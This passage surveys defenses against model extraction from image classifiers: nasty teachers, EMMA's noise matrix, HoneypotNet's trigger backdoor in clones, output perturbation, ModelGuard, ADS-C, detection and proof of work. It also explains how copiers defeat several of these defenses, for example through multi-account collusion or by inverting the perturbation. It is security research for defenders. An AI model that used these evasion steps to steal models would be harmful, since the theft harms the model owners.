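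$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_c\big(V(x),y\big)-\omega\,\tau^2\,\mathrm{KL}\big(V_\tau(x)\,\|\,N_\tau(x)\big)$$

The classification loss keeps the top class correct. The minus sign means that training pushes the teacher's probabilities away from those of its normal twin. The subscript $\tau$ is a *temperature*. Both networks divide their logits by $\tau$ before converting them to probabilities, which flattens the distribution and makes the small probabilities count for more. The KL divergence can grow without limit, so its weight, $\omega\tau^2$, must be chosen carefully. Ma and colleagues set $\tau=4$ and $\omega=0.004$ for CIFAR-10, which gives a weight of 0.064, and $\tau=20$ and $\omega=0.005$ for CIFAR-100, which gives 2.

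Suppose a photograph of a cat goes to both networks, and the classes are cat, dog, frog and truck.

| Network | Cat | Dog | Frog | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Nasty | 0.70 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.20 |

A customer who wants only the top class gets "cat" from both answers. A student that matches the nasty answer learns that this cat looks more like a truck than like a dog. The KL divergence between the two answers is about 0.32, which lowers the teacher's overall training loss. The classification loss is the same for both answers because it depends only on the probability of the true class.

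Ma and colleagues plotted the outputs of a nasty CIFAR-10 network and found several peaks where the normal network had one. For example, bird and dog both scored high on the same picture. The researchers also found that the nasty network's internal features separated the classes about as well as the normal network's, and concluded that the training mainly changes the weights of the last layer.

In the CIFAR-100 experiments, the accuracy of the teacher, an 18-layer residual network, fell only slightly, from 77.44% to 77.42%. The students' results varied widely.

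| Student | No teacher | Normal teacher | Nasty teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShuffleNetV2 | 71.17% | 74.24% | 64.49% |
| MobileNetV2 | 69.12% | 73.11% | 3.45% |
| ResNet-18 | 77.44% | 79.03% | 74.81% |

The MobileNetV2 student's accuracy collapsed, but a ResNet-18 student scored only about four points lower than a student of the normal teacher. The effect was smaller still on CIFAR-10, where a ResNet-18 student of the nasty teacher reached 93.41%. These students also had the teacher's training images and the true labels, which a copier normally lacks. Anyone with both could train a good model without a teacher. The experiments therefore show that a nasty teacher is worse than none, but not that using one stops a copier.

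Ma and colleagues also report that the method works against data-free distillation. But the techniques they mean reconstruct training images from the teacher's weights, which a copier with only API access cannot see.

Jandial, Khasbage and colleagues (2022) responded in *Distilling the Undistillable* with two methods for learning from a nasty teacher, HTC and SCM, which increased what students learned by up to 68.63%. If that figure is in percentage points, it must come from a student whose accuracy had nearly collapsed, like the MobileNetV2 above, and the typical gain would be smaller. Souvik Kundu and co-authors had already questioned the confidentiality of such teachers in 2021. This weakness is to be expected, because the defense deliberately leaves the top class intact and a student can give the other probabilities less weight. The idea has still spread to language models. *Distillation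 Traps and Guards* (2026) calibrates them to be either easier or harder to distill.

### Bilevel objectives

No copier appears in the nasty teacher's loss. The frozen twin is a fixed reference point, and training assumes that an answer far from the twin's will also be bad for a student. To drop that assumption, the defender has to work out what a clone would learn from a given set of answers, which leads to a *bilevel objective*, an optimization problem with another one inside it. Write $\theta$ for the victim's weights, $\phi$ for the simulated clone's, $D$ for the customers' data and $Q$ for the copier's queries. A general form is

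$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\mathcal{L}_c\big(V_\theta(x),y\big)-\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_c\big(C_{\phi^*(\theta)}(x),y\big)\Big]$$

subject to

$$\phi^*(\theta)=\arg\min_\phi\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(V_\theta(x)\,\|\,C_\phi(x)\big)\Big]$$

In the inner problem, the copier trains the best clone it can on the victim's outputs. In the outer problem, the defender chooses a victim that is accurate on customers' images but whose best clone is not. The constant $\lambda$ sets how much of the victim's accuracy the defender will give up to make the clone less accurate.

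Solving the inner problem exactly would mean training a new clone after every small change to the victim. Defenders therefore alternate between training the clone for a few steps and training the defense for a few. Some also estimate how changing the victim's answer would affect the clone after one more training step. Suppose the clone gives a query a 0.50 probability of being a cat, the victim answers 0.90, and one training step moves the clone halfway to the victim's answer, to 0.70. If the defender lowers the answer to 0.70, the clone reaches only 0.60. Each 0.10 taken off the answer lowers the clone's probability by 0.05, and the defender can calculate this rate because the clone is its own. The estimate has the right sign but is too small, because a clone that trains to the end will match the victim's answer, so its probability will fall by the full 0.10.

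Simulating the copier can help only if the copier's queries differ from the customers' images, the clone cannot fully match the victim's answers, or the defender can change probabilities that customers do not use. To see why, suppose the queries follow the same distribution as the customers' data and the clone is flexible enough to match the victim everywhere. The best clone is then identical to the victim, so the two losses in the outer problem are equal and the objective reduces to $(1-\lambda)$ times the victim's own loss. Minimizing this is ordinary training when $\lambda<1$, but when $\lambda>1$ it maximizes the victim's loss and makes the victim useless.

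### AAUG's random weights

*Training a Secure Model Against Data-Free Model Extraction* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) combines an attack-aware objective with the approach of MeCo, a defense by the same first author. The combined defense, AAUG ("attack-aware and uncertainty-guided"), randomly perturbs the victim's weights when the victim answers a query, whereas MeCo perturbs the image. During training, the defender enlarges the weight perturbations on simulated out-of-distribution data and shrinks them on the training data. Another loss term represents the theft and makes the victim more resistant to it.

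A perturbed weight can matter for one input and not for another. In an illustrative example (not AAUG's own procedure), a two-class model has score $s=w_1x_1+w_2x_2$ and gives cat a probability of $1/(1+e^{-s})$. Its weights are $(1,-0.5)$, and the defense randomly adds either 0.75 or −0.75 to $w_2$.

| Query | Without perturbation | With +0.75 | With −0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's input, (3, 0) | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
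| Copier's input, (3, 4) | 0.73 | 0.98 | 0.12 |

The perturbation doesn't change the customer's answer, because the customer's input has a zero where the perturbed weight applies, but it changes the copier's answer from a confident "cat" to a confident "dog". A real network has millions of weights, and training is meant to concentrate the perturbation in directions that hardly affect the answers for familiar images.

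The copier in this example gets an average answer of 0.55 over many queries, which is less informative than 0.73 but still makes cat the more likely class. Perturbations that are symmetric around zero never reverse the average in a two-class model of this kind. To mislead a copier permanently about the top class, AAUG would have to push the weights in a consistent direction for each unfamiliar input, and the attack-aware term rewards such directions during training.

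Wang and colleagues report that AAUG significantly lowers clone accuracy under both soft-label and hard-label data-free attacks, and is substantially more efficient than earlier defenses. The hard-label claim is more interesting because perturbing weights can change the predicted class, which the nasty teacher is designed to avoid.

### A matrix that scrambles the probabilities

Retraining a large victim against a simulated copier takes a lot of compute, and the nasty teacher's changes ended up mostly in the last layer. Some defenders therefore keep the victim's weights fixed and train only the final stage of its output. *Efficient Model Stealing Defense with Noise Transition Matrix* (Wu, Fu and colleagues, CVPR 2024) presents a defense called EMMA, which multiplies the victim's probabilities by a fixed matrix $T$ before returning them. The matrix has one row per class, and each row's entries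 are nonnegative and sum to 1, so the result is still a set of probabilities.

Take three classes, cat, dog and frog, and the matrix

$$T=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0.1&0.4\\0.3&0.5&0.2\\0.1&0.4&0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

For a photograph that the victim scores 0.70 for cat, 0.25 for dog and 0.05 for frog, the returned answer is about 0.43, 0.22 and 0.36. Cat is still on top, but frog now ranks above dog. For a doubtful picture with scores of 0.45, 0.50 and 0.05, the answer becomes 0.38, 0.32 and 0.31, and the top class changes from dog to cat. Such changes lower the victim's accuracy, and they mostly affect customers with unclear pictures.

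To choose the matrix, the defender simulates a copier. Let $k$ be the victim's top class for a query. The defense loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{def}}=-\lambda\log\big[V(x)T\big]_k-(1-\lambda)\log\big(1-C_\phi(x)_k\big)$$

The term with $\lambda$ keeps the correct class prominent in the returned answer. The other term rises with the probability that the simulated clone gives to that class, from 0.11 at a probability of 0.10 to 2.30 at 0.90. It cannot fall below zero, so the defender gains little by making an already bad clone worse. The general objective above has no such limit.

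One training step goes as follows.

1. The defender draws a batch of query images and computes where one training step on the perturbed answers would take the simulated clone.
2. The defender adjusts $T$ to lower the defense loss of the clone after that step.
3. The defender replaces any negative entries of $T$ with zero and rescales each row to add up to 1.
4. The simulated clone takes a real training step on answers from the new matrix.

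After training, the operator needs only one small matrix multiplication per query, which is 100 multiplications for a ten-class victim.

Wu and colleagues tested EMMA against Knockoff Nets with two kinds of query images: a public dataset that does not share the victim's classes, and ImageNet photographs that an earlier group had selected to match the victim's task. They also tested the nasty teacher. The table gives clone accuracy when each defense may lower the victim's accuracy by at most one point. CUB200 contains photographs of 200 bird species.

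| Victim's task | Copier's images | No defense | Nasty teacher | EMMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 85.17% | 76.65% | 61.79% |
| CIFAR-10 | Matched ImageNet | 91.78% | 87.33% | 84.10% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 51.95% | 38.53% | 28.01% |
| CIFAR-100 | Matched ImageNet | 66.82% | 59.79% | 56.73% |
| CUB200 | Caltech256 | 48.93% | 31.06% | 19.10% |
| CUB200 | Matched ImageNet | 62.12% | 46.56% | 36.35% |

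EMMA beats the nasty teacher in every row. On the two CIFAR tasks, however, its effect shrinks when the copier has matching photographs, from 23 points to 8 on CIFAR-10 and from 24 to 10 on CIFAR-100. The doubtful picture in the example suggests that this happens because the victim is less confident about images outside its classes, so the matrix changes their top class more often. EMMA's objective does not explicitly account for unfamiliar inputs, but the defense seems to benefit from them much as MeCo and DNF do.

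With a larger budget of five points and matching photographs, the CIFAR-10 clone still reached 77.52% against EMMA. An older defense that detects unfamiliar queries and answers them misleadingly held the clone to 76.72%, a slightly better result and an exception to EMMA's general lead over its rivals.

Training against a simulated copier makes the defense more effective. Wu and colleagues compared the trained matrix with a uniform one that has the same total amount of noise. On CIFAR-100, the clone reached 15.65% accuracy with the trained matrix and 35.67% with the uniform one, while the victim's accuracy was nearly the same (74.48% and 74.75%). On CIFAR-10, the clone reached 32.41% and 71.43%, respectively. The 32.41% is hard to reconcile with the main results, where the clone reached 52.91% even though the defense lowered the victim's accuracy by more (two points, compared with about 1.5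 here). The clone's accuracy varied by 7.5 points between runs, which explains only part of the gap.

Wu and colleagues prove that training on EMMA's answers amounts to training on wrongly labelled data, with each example weighted according to how well the victim's answer matches the true label. This need not make a clone much less accurate, because a clone that matched the perturbed answers perfectly would be as accurate as the service customers use, which has lost only about a point of accuracy. The protection must therefore come from the clone's failure to match those answers on customers' images, because it memorizes noise, has too few queries, or has queried the wrong pictures. Wu and colleagues attribute the failure to memorization. In their experiments, the gap between clones of defended and undefended models widened as the number of queries grew, which counts against the idea that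 more queries would soon average out the noise.

A copier who learns $T$ can undo the defense. The matrix in the example has an inverse, and multiplying the returned probabilities by that inverse gives the victim's original answer. Wu and colleagues also describe a variant in which the victim reduces its prediction to the top class before the matrix is applied. If the operator then returns the probabilities, a ten-class service can give only ten different answers, and a copier could tell the predicted classes apart by grouping identical answers.

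### HoneypotNet's backdoor

A defender who can steer what a clone learns can do more than lower its accuracy. *HoneypotNet* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) lets the copier succeed but plants a *backdoor* in the clone, a hidden weakness that makes it give a chosen answer whenever a particular pattern, called the trigger, appears in the image. The owner can use the trigger to prove that a suspect model is a copy, or to make the copy fail. (Yixu Wang, the first author, is not the Wang behind MeCo and AAUG.)

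Backdoors normally get into a model through training images that contain the trigger. Here the copier chooses the images, and none of them contain it. HoneypotNet instead exploits the sensitivity of ordinary networks to patterns that push almost any image towards some class. The defender finds such a pattern using a simulated clone, then adjusts the victim's answers on ordinary images so that real clones become sensitive to the same pattern.

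Only the last layer changes. The owner replaces it with a *honeypot layer* $H$, which computes its answer from the victim's existing features. Write $\delta$ for the trigger and $t$ for the target class. The layer minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(H(x),V(x)\big)+\mathcal{L}\big(H(x+\delta),t\big)\Big]$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the cross-entropy loss and $V(x)$ is the original victim's answer. One term keeps ordinary answers close to the original, and the other ties the trigger to the target class. Three steps alternate for 30 rounds.

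1. The simulated clone, an 18-layer residual network, trains for five passes on the honeypot layer's answers.
2. The defender adjusts the trigger so that it pushes the simulated clone towards the target class.
3. The defender retrains the honeypot layer with the loss above.

The defender doesn't need the victim model's training data or knowledge of the copier's images. Wang and colleagues simulated the theft with 5,000 captioned web pictures, while the copier sent 30,000 images from ImageNet. For victim models trained on CIFAR, the trigger is a six-by-six-pixel square that covers about 3.5% of the picture.

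The table gives results for Knockoff Nets, which uses soft labels here, and Black-Box Dissector, a hard-label attack. Arrows go from the value for the undefended victim to the value for HoneypotNet. Trigger success is the share of triggered images that the clone assigns to the target class.

| Victim's task | Knockoff Nets clone accuracy | Trigger success | Hard-label clone accuracy | Trigger success |
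|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 82.96% → 82.28% | 59.35% | 76.64% → 74.97% | 78.59% |
| CIFAR-100 | 52.66% → 50.59% | 85.71% | 40.02% → 38.81% | 80.05% |
| CUB200 | 61.25% → 60.04% | 78.31% | 33.04% → 30.50% | 92.35% |
| Caltech256 | 73.25% → 69.03% | 79.13% | 50.50% → 47.95% | 78.98% |

The clones remain nearly as accurate as before, so HoneypotNet does not prevent extraction. Wang and colleagues regard this as an advantage, since a copier with a good clone has no reason to suspect anything. In the hard-label tests, the clones acquired the backdoor on all four tasks, even though the copier saw only the top class.

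To claim ownership, the owner sends triggered images from other classes to a suspect model and checks whether it classifies more than a set share of them, such as 10%, as the target class. A Knockoff Nets clone of the CIFAR-10 victim classified 54.88% of such images as the target class with HoneypotNet and 1.99% without it. The test requires access to the suspect model, so it can't catch a copier who only uses the clone privately, for example to craft adversarial examples.

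Wang and colleagues tested two methods a copier could use against the backdoor. A detection method that looks for unusually small decisive patterns in images could not distinguish triggered images from clean ones. Pruning, which removes the neurons that seem responsible for a backdoor, left the trigger's success rate high with either 500 or 1,000 clean images. They attribute both results to the trigger exploiting a weakness that resembles the clone's normal behaviour. Training the clone to withstand adversarial patterns would test the backdoor more directly.

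The claim that the honeypot layer adds no risk for the victim is doubtful. Customers' queries go through this layer, and its loss trains it to return the target class on triggered images, so anyone who obtains the trigger could probably fool the service as well as the clone. A copier might even find a similar pattern by searching for one on the clone.

### How well a simulated copier represents a real one

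All of these defenses depend on the simulated theft resembling a real one. The defender has to guess the clone's architecture and the copier's queries, and can be wrong about both.

HoneypotNet gives the best evidence on architecture. The defender always simulated a ResNet-18, and Wang and colleagues varied the copier's network:

| Copier's clone | Trigger success, CIFAR-10 | Trigger success, CIFAR-100 |
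|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 59.17% | 69.55% |
| ResNet-34 | 59.35% | 85.71% |
| ResNet-50 | 59.53% | 67.35% |
| VGG-16 | 97.16% | 87.10% |
| DenseNet121 | 51.68% | 53.72% |

The backdoor reached every architecture, and the one that best matched the simulated clone was not the easiest to infect. This suggests that one simulated network can represent others when training a backdoor, and Wang and colleagues suggest simulating several different networks to improve the results. The success with backdoors may not carry over to defenses that try to lower clone accuracy. A backdoor can exploit a single weakness that the architectures share, but a defender who wants inaccurate clones has to stop every architecture the copier might try. The nasty teacher, for example, ruined MobileNetV2 but hardly hurt ResNet-18. How the simulated clone is trained also matters. In InI, training it alongside the victim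 led to either no protection or a badly damaged victim.

The copier's queries are harder to guess. In EMMA's main experiments, the defender doesn't have to guess them, because it trains the matrix on the same set of images that the copier later sends. The matrix kept much of its effect when Wu and colleagues trained it on matching ImageNet photographs and tested it against a copier using a different dataset. HoneypotNet's web pictures also differed from the copier's. In both cases, however, the simulated and actual queries were all photographs.

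A defender who has no other images could crop, flip or recolour the training images and use the results as stand-in queries. These are a reasonable substitute for the queries of a copier who starts from a few real examples, as in JBDA, but a poor one for a generator's output, which need not resemble altered photographs. They also stay close to what customers send, where the bilevel objective leaves the model the least room to give misleading answers.

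Generated queries also change during the attack. In *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction*, Nguyen, Le and Le-Khac (2025) attribute large swings in clone accuracy to constant changes in the generator's output. Because of these swings, the copier cannot tell which version of the clone is best without some data similar to the victim's. The changing queries also mean that a fixed collection of altered photographs cannot represent the whole attack. To simulate DFME faithfully, the defender would also have to train a generator against the victim, and start again whenever the victim changed. Even that simulation would soon be out of date, because their own attack, MetaDFME, trains its generator to reduce the shift and produces more accurate clones than the previous best method on four image datasets.

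Mathematical guarantees do not close this gap. Learning theory can bound the difference between the simulated queries $S$ and the real ones $Q$ with the *Wasserstein distance* $W(Q,S)$, which is the average distance that the images of one set have to move, pixel by pixel, to turn it into the other. If the clone's loss changes by at most $M$ for each unit that an image moves, then

$$\Big|\min_C \mathcal{L}_Q(C)-\min_C \mathcal{L}_S(C)\Big|\le M\,W(Q,S)$$

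where $\mathcal{L}_Q$ and $\mathcal{L}_S$ are a clone's average losses on the two sets. A victim that is hard to match on the simulated queries must then be nearly as hard to match on the real ones, provided the two sets are close. For images they seldom are. Suppose each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image has to move by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. The distance is $0.2\sqrt{3072}\approx 11$, and with $M=1$ the losses can differ by 11. A clone that guesses evenly among ten classes has a cross-entropy loss of only 2.3, so the bound rules out nothing.

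The defender also has only a finite sample of simulated queries. For losses between 0 and 1, with probability at least $1-p$, the gap between a clone's average loss on $n$ sampled queries and its true average is at most

$$2R_n+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/p)}{2n}}$$

for every clone in the chosen family. The *Rademacher complexity* $R_n$ measures how well the losses in that family can match random coin flips. With 50,000 queries and $p=0.05$, the square root is only about 0.006. But if the clones are flexible enough to be right or wrong on any chosen set of queries, $R_n$ is 0.5 and the bound is at least 1, which is the largest gap possible anyway. Large neural networks come close to this case.

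Even if these bounds were tight, they would only limit how well a clone can match the victim's answers on the copier's queries. The defender cares about the clone's accuracy on customers' images, and a clone can pick the right class without reproducing EMMA's scrambled probabilities.

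## Protecting the answers or the access instead

A defender who trains a victim model against a simulated attacker fixes a guess about that attacker in the model's weights. The third position is to leave the weights unchanged and protect the model's answers or access to the model instead.

Protecting the answers or the access avoids retraining the model. Ullah and Khojasteh (2026) point out in *ADS-C* that training-time defenses need retraining and the original training data, which they consider often undesirable or even infeasible for a large deployed model. Weights also can't be adjusted for each query, so the same network answers a hospital that needs exact probabilities and an anonymous account opened yesterday. An operator who alters the answers can weaken the defense for the hospital, strengthen it for the new account and replace it when a better attack appears. A rule that acts on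 answers can also guarantee a property of every answer, such as that the top class never changes. MeCo, DNF and InI offer no such guarantee. They reduce accuracy only slightly, but a customer can't know which answers changed.

### Choosing misleading probabilities

*Output perturbation* alters the returned probabilities at query time. One well-known version, prediction poisoning or P-poison, comes from the three researchers who designed the Knockoff Nets attack. Like InI's isolation term, it uses a stand-in clone and the direction $\tilde y^{T}G$ in which an answer $\tilde y$ pushes the clone's weights, but P-poison solves a new optimization problem for every query. It looks for the answer that turns this push furthest from the honest one:

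$$\min_{\tilde y}\;\cos\big(\tilde y^{T}G,\;V(x)^{T}G\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|\tilde y-V(x)\|_1\le\epsilon$$

The operator sets the distortion limit $\epsilon$. Suppose the limit is 0.4 and the victim gives a photograph 0.70 for cat, 0.25 for dog and 0.05 for frog. The operator could swap the probabilities of dog and frog, which leaves cat on top. If we consider only the logits of an untrained clone, as in the InI example, the swap turns the push by 35 degrees.

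GRAD (gradient redirection), which Mantas Mazeika and co-authors introduced in 2022, lets the defender choose a direction $z$ in which to push the clone's weights. The defender maximizes $\tilde y^{T}Gz$ under the same limit, which is an easier problem because the objective is linear in the answer. The solution moves $\epsilon/2$ of the probability from the classes with the lowest scores in $Gz$ to the class with the highest.

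Both methods need the stand-in clone's gradients for every query, which helps explain why they were so much slower than MeCo. Customers therefore wait longer for answers.

### Answers that a copier can't restore

A copier who knows how the operator distorts the answers may be able to undo the distortion. *ModelGuard* (Tang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) introduces an attack to test this. The copier applies the operator's distortion rule to many possible answers and records the results in a table. For each distorted answer from the victim, the copier looks up the original answers that could have produced it and trains the clone on their average.

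ModelGuard has two versions. ModelGuard-W is meant for copiers who train on the answers as received. It distorts each answer as much as the limit allows without changing the top class. ModelGuard-S is meant for copiers who try to restore the original answers. It returns the same probabilities for a group of similar answers, so the copier can't tell which one the victim produced.

For each top class, the operator keeps an ordered list of stored answers. When the victim produces a new answer, the operator returns the first stored answer within distance $\epsilon$. If there is none, the operator adds the new answer to the end of the list and returns it unchanged. Suppose the list for cat contains (0.70, 0.25, 0.05), $\epsilon$ is 1.0 and the victim now produces (0.60, 0.10, 0.30). The distance is 0.50, so the customer receives the stored answer, which lowers the probability of frog from 0.30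 to 0.05. Because the operator returns the first match instead of the nearest, the same image always gets the same answer, even as the list grows. If the answer changed over time, it would reveal that the original answer lies near the edge of a group.

Tang and colleagues support this version with a lower limit on the copier's error. Let $Y$ be the victim's original answers to $N$ queries with $K$ classes, $\hat Y$ the returned answers and $\tilde Y$ the copier's reconstruction. Then

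$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde Y-Y\|^2\;\ge\;\frac{NK}{2\pi e}\exp\!\Big(\frac{2}{NK}\,h(Y\,|\,\hat Y)\Big)$$

where $h(Y\,|\,\hat Y)$ measures how uncertain the original answers remain to someone who has seen the returned ones. (The formula has to leave out one probability per answer. Since the probabilities sum to 1, the entropy of all $K$ together is minus infinity and the limit is zero.) No method of reconstruction can beat this limit. It applies to the probabilities, though, and a clone can be accurate without them.

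In the experiments, the copier sent 50,000 real photographs and the distortion limit was 1.0. "Plain" means the copier trained on the answers as received, and "best" is the highest clone accuracy any tested attack achieved. The last column is for an operator who returns only the top class.

| Victim's task | No defense, best | P-poison, plain → best | ModelGuard-W, plain → best | ModelGuard-S, plain → best | Top class only, best |
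|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech256 | 83.00% | 66.20% → 82.80% | 56.02% → 80.83% | 71.72% → 75.17% | 75.81% |
| CUB200 | 71.28% | 49.90% → 71.16% | 32.14% → 67.69% | 52.97% → 55.56% | 53.33% |
| CIFAR-100 | 65.96% | 59.37% → 65.25% | 53.09% → 62.54% | 57.52% → 59.74% | 61.19% |
| CIFAR-10 | 87.86% | 83.61% → 87.20% | 75.06% → 85.63% | 84.11% → 85.36% | 86.16% |

P-poison loses nearly all its effect against the best attack. ModelGuard-S holds up much better, but on CIFAR-10 it lowers the best clone's score by only 2.5 points. It protects the model about as well as returning no probabilities at all, while still giving customers rough probabilities.

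The lookup attack is probably stronger than any attack a real copier could run, because Tang and colleagues kept its table to a manageable size by filling it with answers close to the victim's true ones, which a copier doesn't know. But an older attack, D-DAE, trains a network to restore the answers without this help, and still raised the Caltech256 clone from 66.20% to 80.16% against P-poison. Even if the lookup attack's figures overstate what a real copier could achieve, I would not rely on P-poison's secrecy being hard to break.

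### ADS-C and the top class

ADS-C, from July 2026, gives a firmer guarantee to customers who use only the top class. Ullah and Khojasteh adapted it from antidistillation sampling, a method for language models. The defender trains a small *proxy*, a stand-in for the copier's clone, and computes the direction $g$ in its weights that makes it match the victim less well on held-out images. Two frozen copies of the proxy, $S_+$ and $S_-$, have their weights shifted a small step $\eta$ along $g$ and against it. For each class $k$, the difference between them estimates how much a clone would suffer from learning that the class is more likely:

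$$\Delta_k(x)=\frac{\log S_{+,k}(x)-\log S_{-,k}(x)}{2\eta}$$

The operator multiplies the victim's probability for each class by $e^{\lambda\Delta_k(x)}$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. The original method uses the same strength $\lambda$ for every image, which works badly for classifiers. Classifiers are often so confident that there is almost nothing to distort. On CIFAR-10, the median top probability was above 0.99999. On images where the victim is unsure, the same strength changes the top class. At $\lambda=0.5$ on CIFAR-100, the clone lost 5.9 points of accuracy and the victim lost 12.2.

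ADS-C therefore limits the strength separately for each image. Let $t$ be the victim's top class and $c_k=\Delta_k-\Delta_t$ the rate at which class $k$ catches up with it. The operator uses

$$\lambda(x)=\min\Big(\lambda,\;\min_{k:\,c_k>0}\frac{\log\big(V_t(x)/V_k(x)\big)-m}{c_k}\Big)$$

or zero if this is negative. The small constant $m$, set to 0.05, keeps the top class slightly ahead.

If the photograph scores 0.70 for cat, 0.25 for dog and 0.05 for frog, and the values of $\Delta$ are 0, 1 and 4, then $\lambda=1$ would change the answer to 0.17, 0.17 and 0.66, and the customer would be told "frog". The limit on $\lambda$ is 0.98 for dog and 0.65 for frog, so ADS-C uses 0.65 and returns 0.38, 0.26 and 0.36, which keeps cat narrowly in first place.

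Ullah and Khojasteh tested it against a copier who had the victim's own training images without their labels. The strength was $\lambda=3$.

| Dataset | Victim accuracy, with or without ADS-C | Clone accuracy, no defense | Clone accuracy, ADS-C | Clone trained on the top class only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.70% | 81.44% | 51.80% | 81.55% |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.23% | 47.34% | 29.95% | 47.01% |
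| Tiny-ImageNet | 80.07% | 47.84% | 34.51% | not reported |

The ADS-C formula guarantees that the victim loses no accuracy. However, the defense does not stop a copier who discards the probabilities, and on the two CIFAR tasks that copier does as well as one with undistorted soft labels. Ullah and Khojasteh acknowledge this and argue that the defense removes the incentive to use soft labels. They also tried lifting the limit on a random tenth of the images. The hard-label clone on CIFAR-100 then fell to 38.5%, but the victim lost 6.4 points, so this was not much better than deploying a less accurate model.

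Their claim of "exactly zero" utility loss holds only for customers who ignore the probabilities. For the photograph above, the probabilities went from a fairly clear cat to a near tie between cat and frog. The test also favours the defender, because the proxy always had the same architecture as the clone. Although ADS-C doesn't retrain the victim, Ullah and Khojasteh trained the proxy on the victim's training data, so an operator without that data would need a substitute.

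### Detecting synthetic queries

An operator who can tell which users are copying the model doesn't need to distort the answers given to everyone else. *Model-Guardian* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) detects data-free extraction from the small unnatural traces that image generators leave in their pictures, rather than from what the pictures show.

The operator feeds each queried image to a network already trained to tell real pictures from generated ones. The operator then computes how the sum of that network's outputs changes with each pixel, and passes the resulting map to three classifiers. Yang and colleagues trained one on images from DFME's generator, one on images from a GAN and one on images from a diffusion model, each alongside real photographs. If any classifier flags the query, the operator returns flattened probabilities. After 50,000 queries, the operator closes the account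 if more than half were flagged.

The detector caught 94.92% of individual attack queries, averaged over seven data-free attacks, and wrongly flagged 4.12% of real images. The same paper compares the full defense with older ones under DFME on CIFAR-10:

| Defense | What it changes | Victim accuracy | Clone accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 95.54% | 88.10% |
| EDM | Weights | 95.06% | 83.70% |
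| Proof of work | Price of a query | 93.22% | 81.76% |
| InI | Weights | 94.97% | 78.67% |
| P-poison | Answers | 95.16% | 70.53% |
| Nasty teacher | Weights | 94.72% | 61.79% |
| APGP | Answers, keeping the top class | 95.54% | 52.27% |
| Model-Guardian | Answers and access | 95.54% | 11.81% |

Among the older defenses, neither the kind built into the weights nor the kind applied to the answers consistently performs better. EDM's poor result fits the expectation that its hash would leave DFME's gradient estimates mostly intact.

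A clone of a model protected by Model-Guardian is barely better than guessing, mainly because the detector cuts off the copier's access after 50,000 of a planned 20 million queries. Without the detector, flattening every answer left the clone at 53.53%. A copier with 400 accounts could send all 20 million queries before the operator closed the last account. Yang and colleagues admit that their defense can't resist such collusion, but expect the flattened answers to still hinder the clone.

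An informed copier could easily restore those answers. The operator adds the same number $r$ to each probability and rescales. With ten classes and $r=0.5$, a probability $p$ becomes $(p+0.5)/6$, so the copier only has to multiply by 6 and subtract 0.5. The copier can also easily infer $r$, since a class with almost no probability comes back as 0.083.

Detection also adds computation. Yang and colleagues call the overhead minimal, but computing the pixel map takes 0.077 seconds for a 256-by-256 image, or about 13 images a second, and each of the three classifiers is a larger network than the victim model. More fundamentally, the detector identifies generated images rather than theft, so it isn't designed to flag a copier's real photographs, and it would treat a customer with a legitimate use for generated pictures as an attacker.

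### Charging for queries in computing time

*Proof of work* makes a user's computer solve a puzzle before the operator returns an answer. In 2022, Adam Dziedzic and co-authors proposed a calibrated version to defend against model extraction, with puzzles that get harder as a user's queries reveal more about the model. Ordinary customers should notice little difference, and the operator doesn't have to accuse anyone or alter any answers.

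Attackers can again weaken this defense by using several accounts. Tang and colleagues point out that an operator who tracks how much each user has learned can't stop attackers who divide the queries among themselves. Suppose the puzzle for an account's $n$-th query takes $n/1000$ seconds. A copier who sends 50,000 queries from one account needs about 1.25 million seconds of computing, or two weeks. With 50 accounts of 1,000 queries each, the total falls to 25,000 seconds, or seven hours. An operator could make the first puzzles take longer, but this would slow down every customer.

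The proof-of-work result in the table is hard to interpret. A puzzle doesn't change the victim's answers, so it shouldn't cause the 2.3-point drop in the victim's accuracy. It can lower the clone's accuracy only by making the copier send fewer or different queries.

### What an operator can't learn from queries

*Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses* (Karchmer, 2022) gives a general account of *observational* defenses, which try to detect extraction from the statistics of a user's queries. It calls such a defense *complete* if honest customers can use the model freely and *sound* if it catches copiers before they reconstruct the model.

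A standard result in statistics shows why the two aims conflict. Let $P$ be the distribution of a customer's queries and $Q$ that of a copier's. For any test,

$$\text{share of copiers caught}-\text{share of customers accused}\;\le\;\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$$

where $\mathrm{TV}$ is the total variation distance. If the two distributions are identical, a test that catches 30% of copiers also accuses 30% of customers. For $n$ independent queries, the distance is at most $n$ times the distance for one. If that is 0.001, an operator who sees 20 queries from an account and tolerates 1% false accusations can catch at most 3% of copiers. Spreading queries over many accounts therefore weakens every test that examines accounts one at a time.

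The restriction to efficient defenses in Karchmer's title also matters, because two distributions can differ without any fast test telling them apart, much as encrypted text looks random to someone without the key. Cryptographers have designed learning algorithms that use this to hide what they are learning from anyone who watches the queries.

Random answers have limits of their own. Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction*, consider an operator who returns the wrong label with probability at most $\rho<1/2$ in a two-class task. A copier can repeat each query and take the majority answer. If the attack needs $q$ queries without the defense, it needs at most

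$$\frac{8}{(1-2\rho)^2}\;q\,\ln\frac{q}{\delta}$$

with it, at the price of an extra chance $\delta$ of failure. For $q=1000$, $\rho=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$, this is about 124,000 queries. In their experiments on simple linear classifiers, random errors of this kind raised the price of a copy from $0.09 to $3.65 at Amazon's rates. ADS-C and ModelGuard-S avoid the problem by always giving the same image the same answer.

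### Language models

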